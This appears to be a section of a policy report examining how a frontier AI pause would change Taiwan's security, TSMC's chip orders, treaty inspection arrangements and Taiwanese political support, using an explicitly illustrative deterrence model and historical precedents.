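Relocation and a frontier AI pause could reduce Taiwan's orders by the same amount, but relocation would leave the United States much less dependent on the island. Suppose American companies need 100 accelerators a year and get 90 of them from Taiwan. If TSMC moves production of 36 to Arizona, Taiwan makes 54 and other places make 46. If a pause cuts American demand by 40%, companies need only 60, of which Taiwan makes 54 and other places make 6. If a war then closed Taiwan's fabs, the United States would still get 46% of the new accelerators it needed in the relocation case, but only 10% in the pause case.

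Relocation also changes dependence on Taiwan more slowly than a pause could. A fab takes years to build and remains in use for decades, so relocation gives all three governments time to adjust and is hard to reverse. A pause could cut orders within months, and demand could return just as quickly if the agreement collapsed.

Export controls are an even less exact comparison to a global pause. They restrict China while American companies keep buying chips, whereas a pause would restrict both countries and require China's consent. China's response to one-sided controls is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave under limits it had helped negotiate.

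## How a frontier AI pause would change the risk to Taiwan

A frontier AI pause would weaken China's motive to cut off the supply of American AI chips, but it might also make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan, so an attack could become less or more likely. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much of that willingness comes from AI chips, which nobody has measured. A cap on training looks safer for Taiwan than deep cuts in chip production, and the end of a pause could be more dangerous than its beginning.

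Few authors who propose a pause discuss Taiwan's security. Scher and colleagues are the main exception, and they focus mainly on who would sign their draft treaty and who would inspect the island's fabs. Most of the other authors cited below write about the AI race, onshoring or arms control, so applying their arguments to Taiwan under a pause is this report's own inference.

### The model under a pause

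Suppose a strict and lasting pause cuts D, the value to China of denying chips to a rival, from 10 to 3. A rival that has stopped training stronger models loses less when its supply of new chips stops. Suppose also that G, the value of captured fabs, falls from 5 to 4 because the fabs would have fewer of their most profitable orders. L, China's own economic loss from a war, falls only from 40 to 38, because most of that loss has little to do with AI accelerators. The table shows the result for three values of r, the probability that China's leaders assign to American intervention.

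| | r | Expected gains | Expected losses | Gains minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.50 | 67.75 | 70 | −2.25 |
| Pause | 0.50 | 60.2 | 68 | −7.8 |
| Pause | 0.45 | 62.8 | 65 | −2.2 |
| Pause | 0.40 | 65.4 | 62 | +3.4 |

These numbers are invented and show only that the answer depends on r. If r stays at 0.50, Taiwan is safer than before; at 0.45, almost nothing changes; and at 0.40, deterrence fails. The break-even point is near 0.43.

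The effect of a pause on Taiwan's security therefore depends on how much of America's willingness to fight comes from AI chips. If they contribute 5 of the 50 percentage points in r, a pause that completely removed their contribution would leave Taiwan about as safe as before, but if they contribute 10, it would lead to an attack.

The record suggests that demand for AI chips contributes little to American protection of Taiwan. The United States protected Taiwan when the island exported sugar and rice, and American public support for it slipped in 2026 while orders for AI chips soared. According to Domino Theory, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, told *Foreign Policy* that geography, values and democracy had made the island important before semiconductors did. The United States also has interests in Taiwan that a pause would not affect. According to a chapter published by the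 Hoover Institution, if Taiwan fell, American alliances would lose much of their credibility, the United States might lose military and commercial access to the region, and worried allies might build nuclear weapons.

But r measures what Beijing expects, and Beijing may interpret the record differently. If China's leaders think Trump values Taiwan mostly for its chips, a pause would lower r even if they are wrong about him.

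### How a pause could make an attack more likely

The AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. China wanted the island long before large language models existed, whereas American AI companies now rely on it heavily. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone uses 150 supply-chain partners there. If the article is right, a pause would weaken America's reason to defend Taiwan more than China's reason to attack it.

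In the model, this view implies that D was never near 10. If D starts at 3 and a pause lowers it to 1, the gap between losses and gains grows only from 9.25 to 9.8. The benefit would disappear if r fell by half a percentage point. Almost any pause would then leave Taiwan slightly worse off, although China would still be far from attacking.

As evidence, the Council on Foreign Relations cites a proposal by Chinese regulators to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. It argues that a government that wanted to capture the fabs would not be preparing to do without them. This is evidence against a large G but not against a large D, because China would lose less by putting TSMC out of action if Chinese companies no longer used it.

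In *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, Taiwan's foreign minister ties the island's case for American support to the AI race, arguing that export controls and software cannot keep the United States ahead without Taiwanese hardware (Lin, 2026). A pause would suspend the race that this argument depends on.

Domino Theory warns that onshoring chip production could embolden China by making a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply tolerable to the United States. A pause could make such a disruption tolerable to AI companies that had stopped expanding, though not to makers of phones, cars and weapons.

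Taiwan would also have less money for its own defence. In the middle estimate given earlier, a worldwide halt to AI chip production would have cost TSMC $53 billion of its 2026 sales. If half of that had been taxable profit, Taiwan would have lost about $5 billion in revenue from its 20% corporate tax. That is nearly a third of the 2024 defence budget, which was about $17 billion, based on Domino Theory's report that TSMC's revenue that year, about $90 billion, was 5.4 times the budget. TSMC's suppliers, workers and shareholders would pay less tax too.

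This argument is weaker than the one about American interest. Even after such a halt, TSMC would earn about as much as it did in 2025, so the government would lose a recent windfall but keep most of its older revenue. A boom also does not guarantee good defences. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 David Feith, a former White House official, warned against underinvestment in asymmetric defence, meaning relatively cheap weapons such as mines and mobile missiles.

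### Taiwan as a bargaining item

A global pause would need China's consent, and Beijing could ask for concessions over Taiwan in return. It might want Washington to openly oppose Taiwanese independence or to stop selling the island weapons. Trump has already called those arms sales a negotiating chip. Before the September summit, the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that American policymakers would find it increasingly difficult to separate AI from Taiwan.

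Beijing may already be linking its threats against Taiwan to American export controls. In October 2025, the day after Trump met Xi in South Korea, the Chinese embassy posted on X that a Chinese satellite system covered the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters. The post was ostensibly aimed at Taiwanese separatists, but Domino Theory reads it as a threat to the AI chip supply if the export controls continued.

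*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether Trump might accept a world divided into great-power spheres of influence. It suggests he would be unlikely to simply hand over Taiwan, because the island matters so much to AI. A pause would weaken that reason for refusing to do so.

How much Beijing could extract from Washington in return for a pause depends on which government wanted it more. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump rejected even a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit on both countries might not be achievable. If an American president later changed course, it would probably be out of alarm about AI, and that urgency would weaken the president's bargaining position.

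China might want a pause more than the United States does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, includes a scenario in which an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and Washington accepts a slowdown that inspectors monitor mainly in the United States. Since Washington would be giving up its lead, it could ask China for restraint towards Taiwan in exchange. But China would have little reason to agree if it had just won a concession by threatening war.

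The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give Beijing influence over Taiwan even without a side deal. The whole Executive Council, including China, would have to approve any transfer of equipment for making AI chips between members. If Taiwan were treated as an outsider, such transfers to it would be refused by default, and transfers of machines that make other advanced chips would also need permission. TSMC uses much of the same equipment to make phone processors and AI accelerators, so China could also obstruct its expansion in chips unrelated to AI.

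China could also claim that its own signature covered Taiwan. The nuclear arrangement that Scher and colleagues want to copy avoids this problem because it rests on an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip supply chains, is another precedent. According to Voice of America, the State Department lists Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant", separately from the 25 signatories. However, Washington could arrange that without asking Beijing, and it could not do the same for a global pause.

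### How a pause could make an attack less likely

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not discuss a pause, but their account of the denial motive implies that a credible one would reduce the risk to Taiwan, since China would have no imminent American breakthrough to prevent. Some people in Beijing may take the prospect of such a breakthrough seriously. Defense One reported in 2025 that Chinese state media were increasingly receptive to predictions of human-level AI by 2029.

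The pause would have to be credible to Beijing as well as Washington. If Chinese intelligence suspected a secret American project, D might be higher than in an open race, because Beijing would take the secrecy as a sign that the United States was close to something important.

A pause might also slow military uses of AI that would leave less time to stop a crisis. Domino Theory describes how AI could cut the time China needs to plan a military exercise from days to hours, giving Taipei and Washington less warning. It also notes that AI-assisted cyberattacks could damage TSMC's production without open combat. Limits on new frontier models would not remove these dangers, because armed forces could keep adapting existing models. The limits might also hinder the island's defense, since Taiwan is adopting American AI for its drones and command systems.

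The draft treaty would open Taiwan's chip plants to inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains why inspecting them could be easier than controlling nuclear material. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

This concentration could give both powers a reason to leave the fabs alone. As long as TSMC made most of the world's accelerators under inspection, Washington and Beijing would each have a good idea of how many new chips the other was getting. A war would end that visibility, and as companies tried to rebuild production elsewhere, each government would have to worry about plants that inspectors had not found.

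There is little evidence from nuclear sites that the presence of inspectors would also discourage an attack. Inspectors can report what a plant is doing, but they can't protect it from a government that has decided to act. Russia captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in 2022 even though it was under international safeguards. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian facilities that inspectors had visited for years.

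Beijing would also learn a great deal about Taiwan's fabs from inspections. The draft treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China unfiltered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Chinese chipmakers might use it to catch up, and military planners might learn which parts of a plant to sabotage and which to spare.

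### What each pause design would do

Stricter designs would reduce China's motives more, but they would also reduce America's stake more. The table uses invented values of D, G and L for each design to show how far r could fall from 0.50 before China attacked.

| Design | D | G | L | Gap at r = 0.50 | Fall in r that triggers an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, or a wait of a few weeks | 10 | 5 | 40 | 2.25 | 2.0 points |
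| Cap on the largest training runs | 6 | 5 | 40 | 6.25 | 5.6 points |
| Freeze on total AI compute | 3 | 4 | 38 | 7.8 | 7.0 points |
| Halt to AI chip production | 1 | 3 | 37 | 9.35 | 8.4 points |

A training cap would leave D fairly high because American companies and armed forces would still want new chips to run existing models. For the same reason, it should hardly lower r. Taiwan would gain 3.6 points of extra room, while American interest in the island would fall only slightly.

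A production halt would give r only 2.8 points more room to fall than a training cap would, and it would end America's need for new AI chips from Taiwan. A halt would be better for Taiwan only if the resulting loss of American interest lowered r by less than 2.8 points more than a cap did. If AI chips matter to Washington at all, that is a considerable risk for a modest gain. A compute freeze falls between the two, because American companies would need Taiwan again when their accelerators wore out.

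The training cap leaves huge numbers of accelerators in working order, so a government that broke the agreement could resume training quickly. Beijing might therefore feel less secure under a cap than under a halt, in which case D would not fall as far as 6.

A pause that bound only the United States would be harder to justify for Taiwan's sake. American demand for chips could fall while China accepted no limits or inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-only pause might last about six months before the closest Chinese company caught up. Washington would then face strong pressure to resume AI development.

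### How the length of a pause matters

A pause of a few months would hardly change American dependence on Taiwan. Ketagalan Media's *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Still Constrains U.S.-China Relations* (2026) points out that no other country could reproduce the island's concentration of chipmaking in the short term. American leaders would know they would soon need those chips again, so r should stay close to its old level.

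D would stay close to its old level too, because both governments would plan for the end of the pause. American companies would keep building data centres, and Chinese leaders would expect the race to resume with the United States better equipped. If Beijing wanted to disrupt the American build-up, a fixed end date could give it a reason to act before the new data centres were full. That reason would be weaker if the agreement made renewal likely or lifted its limits gradually.

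Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might not be enough to make AI safe, and that theirs could last for decades. Over that time, limits on research could hurt Taiwan more than lost orders would. Their draft treaty restricts advances in both the design and manufacture of AI-relevant chips. TSMC stays ahead by introducing a new manufacturing process every few years, and if the treaty banned or delayed those processes, Chinese chipmakers would find it easier to catch up.

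The same rules would bind China, and Washington could use its seat on the Executive Council to block exports of foreign chipmaking machines. But Chinese firms could argue that copying a process TSMC had used for years was not an advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also warns that limits on the spread of chips encourage countries to develop their own supply chains. If years of catching up lowered L from 38 to 32, the gap in the model would shrink from 7.8 to 1.8 even if r stayed at 0.50.

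Taiwan could use a long pause to strengthen its forces, and the United States could use it to build more ships and missiles. China could do the same. A long pause would therefore help Taiwan only if Taiwan and the United States used the time better than China did.

### If the agreement breaks down

A pause could look harmless while it lasted and still leave Taiwan exposed when it ended. China's motive to deny chips could return overnight if its intelligence services found a secret American project or if Washington withdrew from the agreement. But American readiness to defend Taiwan might take years to recover if the United States had sold the island fewer weapons or moved forces elsewhere during the pause. Suppose r had fallen to 0.45, the level at which the pause leaves Taiwan about as safe as before. If D, G and L then returned to their old values while r did not, China's expected gains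 would exceed its losses by about 3.4.

A government planning to break the agreement and race to superintelligence before others could stop it might also want to disable Taiwan's fabs so that its rival could not respond. China would be badly placed to try this soon. In 2025 it produced the equivalent of about 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, compared with about 4 million from the United States, according to Domino Theory. Destroying the fabs would still leave the United States with far more working AI processors than China. The plan would make more sense after a long pause, once the American stock had aged and China's factories had improved.

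Enforcing a pause could also lead to an attack on Taiwan. As a last resort, the draft treaty lets a member sabotage, seize or bomb facilities to stop another country or group from building superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. Other members agree not to retaliate against such an action if it is measured. China could accuse a Taiwanese fab of making unregistered accelerators and present a blockade or missile strike as enforcement of the treaty.

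Scher and colleagues foresaw this kind of abuse. Their draft requires credible evidence and a public statement of the conditions for stopping, and it forbids using enforcement as a pretext for taking territory. However, it rules out only permanent occupation, so an invader could call its presence temporary. The Executive Council would review each action, but it decides by consensus, which suggests that China could block a ruling against itself.

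Governments have used or considered force against dangerous technology before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that published the draft treaty, has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes this view but considers such enforcement unlikely to be necessary. It argues that if leaders understood that racing to superintelligence would probably cause a war, fear of that war might be enough to make them keep the agreement. This would protect Taiwan from attacks genuinely meant to enforce the agreement, but a government could still use enforcement as an excuse to attack the island.

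The enforcement clause could also benefit Taiwan. If China captured the fabs and used them to break the treaty, the United States could invoke the clause to disable them. That would lower G, although Washington might disable the fabs even without a treaty.

Leaving the agreement would be especially damaging for Taiwan. The draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and then surrender or permanently disable its AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States would lose data centres and some fabs, but Taiwan would lose its most important industry and what remained of the silicon shield if its special arrangement included the same terms.

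## Whether Taiwan would support limits on frontier AI

Taiwan's government does not appear to have taken a public position on a frontier AI pause or on superintelligence. It promotes AI as an industry and has strong economic reasons to dislike strict limits. But it has followed American restrictions on technology for decades, and it would probably join a pause if the United States did. Its consent would matter more for enforcing a pause than for adopting one, because inspectors would need honest help from the people who make the chips.

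### What the government has said

Taiwan's AI law encourages the industry and sets no limit on how capable AI systems may become. The legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. It has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the Act puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge and directs the Ministry of Digital Affairs to classify AI risks in line with international practice. The ministry's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, lists seven principles, including safety, accountability and human autonomy. It also promises subsidies, tax incentives and places to test new products.

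In June 2025 the Taipei Times reported that the government's AI spending plan, the Ten AI Initiatives, would cover three kinds of application, three key technologies and four infrastructure projects. The newspaper said up to NT$100 billion ($3.4 billion) from a national development fund would help industries adopt AI. According to the Stimson Center, the plan also aims to train more specialists and expand computing capacity in Taiwan, partly because a low birth rate is causing labour shortages. In June 2026 a new national committee chose education, medicine, finance and the courts as the first uses of "sovereign AI", meaning systems built on Taiwanese data and democratic values, according to 中央社's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026).

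A cap on the largest training runs would not affect most of this plan, since schools and hospitals can use existing models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would interfere more, because Taiwan would need approval and on-site inspectors for a training run of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a trillion tokens (pieces of words).

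Taiwan has also backed Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on the AI supply chain. On 27 January 2026, Taipei and Washington agreed in a joint statement to "endorse the principles" of the declaration, according to Focus Taiwan. They did not say in the statement whether Taiwan would ever sign it. At the same talks, both sides called peace in the Taiwan Strait crucial to global economic security, according to FINDIT's *The 2026 Sixth Taiwan-U.S. Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD) Concludes*. That wording does not commit the United States to anything, but it shows that Taipei hopes to gain security from its place in the AI industry.

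The government came closest to discussing a pause in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. A Cabinet spokeswoman replied that AI was still an important global trend and that the Ten AI Initiatives would continue (謝, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*, 2026). She repeated the premier's slogan that computing power is national power. A deputy head of the science council said the government would take two years to set up risk management for AI and would respond to international developments. The council's head had said a day earlier that any AI Taiwan develops or uses must preserve human autonomy (台灣大紀元, *降低AI風險 國科會：著重人類自主*, 2026). None of the three officials supported or opposed a binding limit.

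President Lai has said that the world will rely more on Taiwan as demand for AI grows, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026). If he expects Taiwan to benefit from that growth, he is unlikely to campaign for a pause.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister until 2024, has gone further than the government. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for poorly understood systems should go to areas known to be safe. This would suit TSMC better than most proposals, because companies would still buy the chips. *AI safety debate heats up* (Liao, 2026) reports that T.H. Tung, chairman of the Taiwanese electronics maker Pegatron, compared the AI race to three sports cars speeding through city streets but wanted to control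 the risks without halting innovation.

The government's silence reveals little about what it would do if Washington wanted a pause. On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt to build a global system to control AI (張, 2026, *川普再表明拒絕約束AI發展！宣布美官方文件將改稱「超級智慧SI」*). As long as that remains American policy, Taipei would anger Washington by supporting a pause and has no need to oppose one.

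### Its record on export controls

TSMC has already given up a major customer because of American rules. In September 2020 it stopped supplying Huawei, which had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC's revenue still rose by about 30% in 2020 because other customers quickly took the capacity. A strict worldwide pause would hurt TSMC more, since no other group of buyers could replace the lost AI orders.

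In 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's governing party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026), but Taiwan kept both companies on the list.

Enforcement has been weaker than the policy. As late as June 2026, sending an AI chip to China without American permission was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. When the authorities made their first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers in May, they had to rely on charges of falsifying documents. The Straits Times also reports that their press release omitted the alleged route through Japan and the suspicion that at least one batch of servers had already got through. In October, prosecutors indicted ten people accused of selling restricted American military-grade chips to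 China through Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026).

Taiwan is preparing to close the gap in the law. Smuggling AI servers or the latest chips would carry up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500 or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine is less than a fifth of what 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators cost in 2025, so only the prison term is likely to deter a serious smuggler. The economics ministry also plans to align Taiwan's controls with the American foreign direct product rule, according to Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026). Under that rule, the United States can restrict goods made abroad with American technology.

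The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the change was due to commitments Taiwan had made in its trade agreement with the United States, which also cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. Taipei evidently will restrict its own exporters when Washington offers something valuable in return. Companies bear a cost, however, and shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2% and 4.4%, respectively, on the morning the plan became public in June.

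Complying with these controls has been easier for Taiwan than complying with a pause would be. The controls restrict sales to a country that threatens Taiwan, and American customers have bought whatever TSMC could make. A pause would restrict sales to Taiwan's most important protector. Based on this record, Taiwan would probably comply with a pause reluctantly, but it is hard to tell how thoroughly.

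### How Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons programme

Taiwan has once before given up a technology that some of its leaders thought essential to its survival. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, and Taiwan secretly began working on its own a few years later. It bought a research reactor from Canada that could produce plutonium, and its scientists studied how to separate the plutonium from used fuel. In 1976, after American officials confronted it over this work, Taiwan promised not to separate plutonium.

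The work resumed in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence of it. American officials then demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor and dismantle its plutonium facilities, and the government agreed. Taiwan was in a weak position to refuse because it depended on the United States for weapons and for fuel for the nuclear power stations that produced more than a third of its electricity.

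Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 not to develop nuclear weapons, but its weapons programme continued. International inspectors visited the reactor during those years, but the decisive evidence came from an insider. An AI agreement might therefore need to protect employees who report violations, as well as provide for factory inspections.

### How inspectors work in a country outside the United Nations

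Taiwan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, while its government still held China's seat at the United Nations. The seat passed to Beijing in October 1971. That December, Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency made an agreement for the agency to check nuclear material and equipment in Taiwan. In the same month, the agency's board recognised Beijing as China's only representative, and Taiwan lost its membership.

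The International Atomic Energy Agency continued its inspections in Taiwan anyway. Taiwan said it would still follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency kept its existing agreements in force while describing its relations with Taipei as non-governmental. When the United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act preserved the American side of the arrangement, and unofficial offices in Taipei and Washington took over communication. Inspectors still count nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and report their findings under the name "Taiwan, China", though Taiwan has no vote in the agency. Taiwan shut its last operating power reactor in May 2025, but its used fuel still needs inspection.

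A chip agreement could copy several of these steps. Taiwan would declare that it accepts the limits, sign an inspection agreement with the United States and the new agency, and let unofficial offices handle disputes. Foreign suppliers could make inspection a condition of sale, as the United States did with nuclear fuel and equipment. ASML's machines would be an obvious place to start, because they soon stop working without the company's spare parts.

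Getting Beijing to accept the agreement would be harder. In 1971 Beijing inherited an existing arrangement, whereas a chip agreement would be new. China would have a reason to tolerate it, because it would need inspectors in Taiwan to be sure that American companies were keeping to the limits. But it would probably insist on the name "Taiwan, China", which Taiwan's present government rejects.

Chips would also be harder to account for than reactor fuel. An inspector could count the silicon wafers entering a fab, record which design the machines printed on each one, and follow the finished accelerators through packaging. But about 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, so 100,000 accelerators, enough for a major data centre, would need perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 wafers, allowing for defective chips. That is at most 0.02% of the roughly 15 million wafers of all kinds that TSMC shipped in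 2025.

Because that estimate is rough, inspectors would need the company's help. TSMC's records identify every wafer, and its staff would notice a false entry long before an outsider did. Secret production is also harder because packaging accelerators requires special equipment and scarce high-bandwidth memory. But TSMC would have more secrets to protect than the nuclear institute did, since Taiwan imported most of its nuclear technology.

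### Agreements that have made room for Taiwan

Most treaties admit only states, and few governments recognise Taiwan as one. Taiwan has joined some agreements anyway, when other governments needed its participation badly enough. The World Trade Organization admits separate customs territories as well as states, which allowed Taiwan to join in January 2002, a few weeks after China.

Fishing offers a closer comparison to chips. Taiwan has one of the largest tuna fleets in the Pacific, so catch limits would not work if it ignored them. The 2000 treaty for managing those fish lets a "fishing entity" take part in decisions if it agrees to follow the rules. Taiwan participates on those terms as Chinese Taipei, alongside China. An AI agreement could create a similar category for any territory that makes advanced chips.

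Taiwan has fared worse where its participation depended on an invitation. The World Health Organization began inviting Taiwan to observe its annual assembly in 2009, when Taiwan had a president Beijing was willing to deal with. The invitations stopped after the DPP, Taiwan's present governing party, returned to power in 2016.

### Why Taiwan could not easily block a pause

Taiwan has obvious reasons to resist a strict pause. AI drives its fastest economic growth in decades, many of its people believe that chips protect them, and a pause could either help or harm its security. Even talk of a slowdown may have cost its investors money. *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％* (張, 2026) reports that TSMC's American-listed shares fell 3.52% on 14 September, after calls to slow AI development. But oil prices and bond yields were also rising that day. *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent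 chip demand* (Liu, 2026) cites chip industry sources who predicted soon afterwards that demand would keep growing despite the calls.

Taiwan would find it hard to resist limits, because the United States could restrict what TSMC makes without Taiwan's consent. It could forbid American companies from buying new accelerators and use the foreign direct product rule to block sales to buyers elsewhere, as it did with chips for Huawei. Other supplier countries could join in. By April 2026 the signatories of Pax Silica included Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to the Stimson Center. Together with the United States, these countries supply most of the machines and memory that AI chips require.

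The main threat Taiwan could make is to withhold chips, but it is reluctant to do so. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its unofficial embassy there, then reversed the decision after two days. Withholding chips from the United States would be far more dangerous, because Taiwan would be punishing the country it hopes will defend it. Taipei could ask its many supporters in Congress to oppose a pause, but Nvidia and the cloud companies would probably lobby for the same result with more money.

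Refusing inspectors would not help Taiwan either, because under the draft treaty only monitored plants could go on filling permitted orders.

If Taiwan's government accepted the rules only because it had no choice, it might enforce them badly. It could give inspectors the access they asked for but assign few people to check customers, or prosecute smugglers only on minor charges. The danger would grow over time if TSMC's factories stood partly idle while secret buyers offered high prices. Even a willing company can miss violations, as happened when chips that TSMC made for another customer ended up in Huawei's accelerators. Governments that wanted the pause to last would so have good reason to make Taiwan better off for keeping it.

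### What could win Taiwan's support

A formal American defence commitment would be the most valuable offer to Taiwan, because it would address the fear that a pause might make the United States less willing to fight. It is also the hardest to obtain. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve a treaty, and polls show that most Americans do not favour such a commitment. China would almost certainly refuse to join a pause that included one. A treaty also might not last. President Jimmy Carter ended the previous one on a year's notice without a vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him.

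In 1982, Washington told Beijing that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. To reassure Taipei, President Ronald Reagan gave it the Six Assurances, one of which was that Washington would not consult Beijing in advance about those sales. Trump's description of an arms package as a negotiating chip with Beijing fits badly with that assurance, so Taiwan's leaders would have reason to doubt a similar promise made alongside an AI agreement.

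Taiwan could trust arms deliveries more than promises, since a later US president cannot take back missiles that have already arrived. Washington could release the delayed $14 billion package and deliver the most useful weapons before any limits took effect. The timing matters because Beijing might make an end to arms sales a condition of signing. Washington would also have to offer weapons that Taiwan was willing to buy. In late 2025 Lai proposed about $40 billion in extra defence spending, but the opposition majority in the legislature at first kept the bill off its agenda.

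Guaranteed purchases could make up for lost sales under a mild pause but hardly under a strict one. In the middle estimates given earlier, a cap on the largest training runs would have cost TSMC $9 billion in sales in 2026, and a halt to making AI chips would have cost it $53 billion. That one-year loss under a halt is more than the $39 billion the 2022 CHIPS Act set aside for American chip factories over several years. Governments would pay less if they replaced only TSMC's profits and fixed costs, since TSMC would save on materials.

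The form of the guarantee would affect whether Taiwan believed it. Congress could refuse to renew annual payments, whereas TSMC could enforce a long-term contract with an American company in court. The contracts would have to cover permitted chips or unused capacity, because buying the restricted accelerators would defeat the pause. If Washington paid for a factory to stand idle, the money would replace Taiwan's lost earnings but would not make American companies depend on the factory.

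A role in verification would last longer, because other governments would need Taiwan's help for as long as TSMC made most of the world's accelerators. Taiwanese engineers could help design the inspections, and the inspection agency could put its technical centre near the fabs in Hsinchu. This would give Taiwan regular contact with governments that otherwise avoid official dealings with it. The role would be worth less to Taiwan if China could keep Taiwanese staff out or learn TSMC's secrets from inspection reports. Before inspectors arrived, Taipei would therefore want written limits on what they could record and share.

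A seat in the talks would help Taiwan obtain those limits. An invitation to observe would be worth little because Beijing could have it withdrawn after an election it disliked, as the World Health Organization's treatment of Taiwan shows. A place written into the agreement, like the one in the fishing treaty, would be safer. China might accept that if the name Taiwan used and the rules made clear that it was not joining as a state. If China refused, the United States could consult Taipei before each round of negotiations, but Taiwan would have to trust Washington to represent its interests against Beijing's.

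The most believable offer would therefore combine early arms deliveries with a permanent role in verification, and add private purchase contracts if the limits were mild. Taiwan might still dislike the bargain, but it would receive part of the benefit before its chip orders fell, and other governments would have a continuing reason to keep their commitments.

### Differences between the parties

No major party in Taiwan appears to have taken a position on a pause, so any forecast of their views has to draw on related disputes. Both main parties want a strong AI industry. The DPP's foreign minister has argued that the United States should support Taiwan because of the AI race. Ko Ju-chun, a legislator from the opposition KMT, led the work on Taiwan's AI Basic Law, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025).

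DPP leaders would probably demand stronger American assurances. Their voters were the most willing to accept higher living costs to protect Taiwan's chip lead in the 2024 survey experiment, and they trust Beijing least. The party's leaders might see a pause negotiated between Washington and Beijing as a deal made without consulting Taiwan, and might object to inspectors working under the name "Taiwan, China".

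A KMT president might find it easier to get Taiwan a seat. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer under a KMT president, who accepted a formula on "one China" that the DPP rejects. But the party would not necessarily welcome limits on the industry. KMT politicians attacked the government in 2025 for letting TSMC expand so much in Arizona, and they could similarly attack a government that let foreign inspectors decide what TSMC may produce.

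The DPP and the KMT might have to cooperate whichever of them governs. The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together have a majority in the current legislature, which would probably have to approve an inspection agreement. Lai's DPP government could not promise compliance without some of their votes. Taiwan elects a new president and legislature in January 2028, so an agreement that only one party supported might face a serious test soon after it began.
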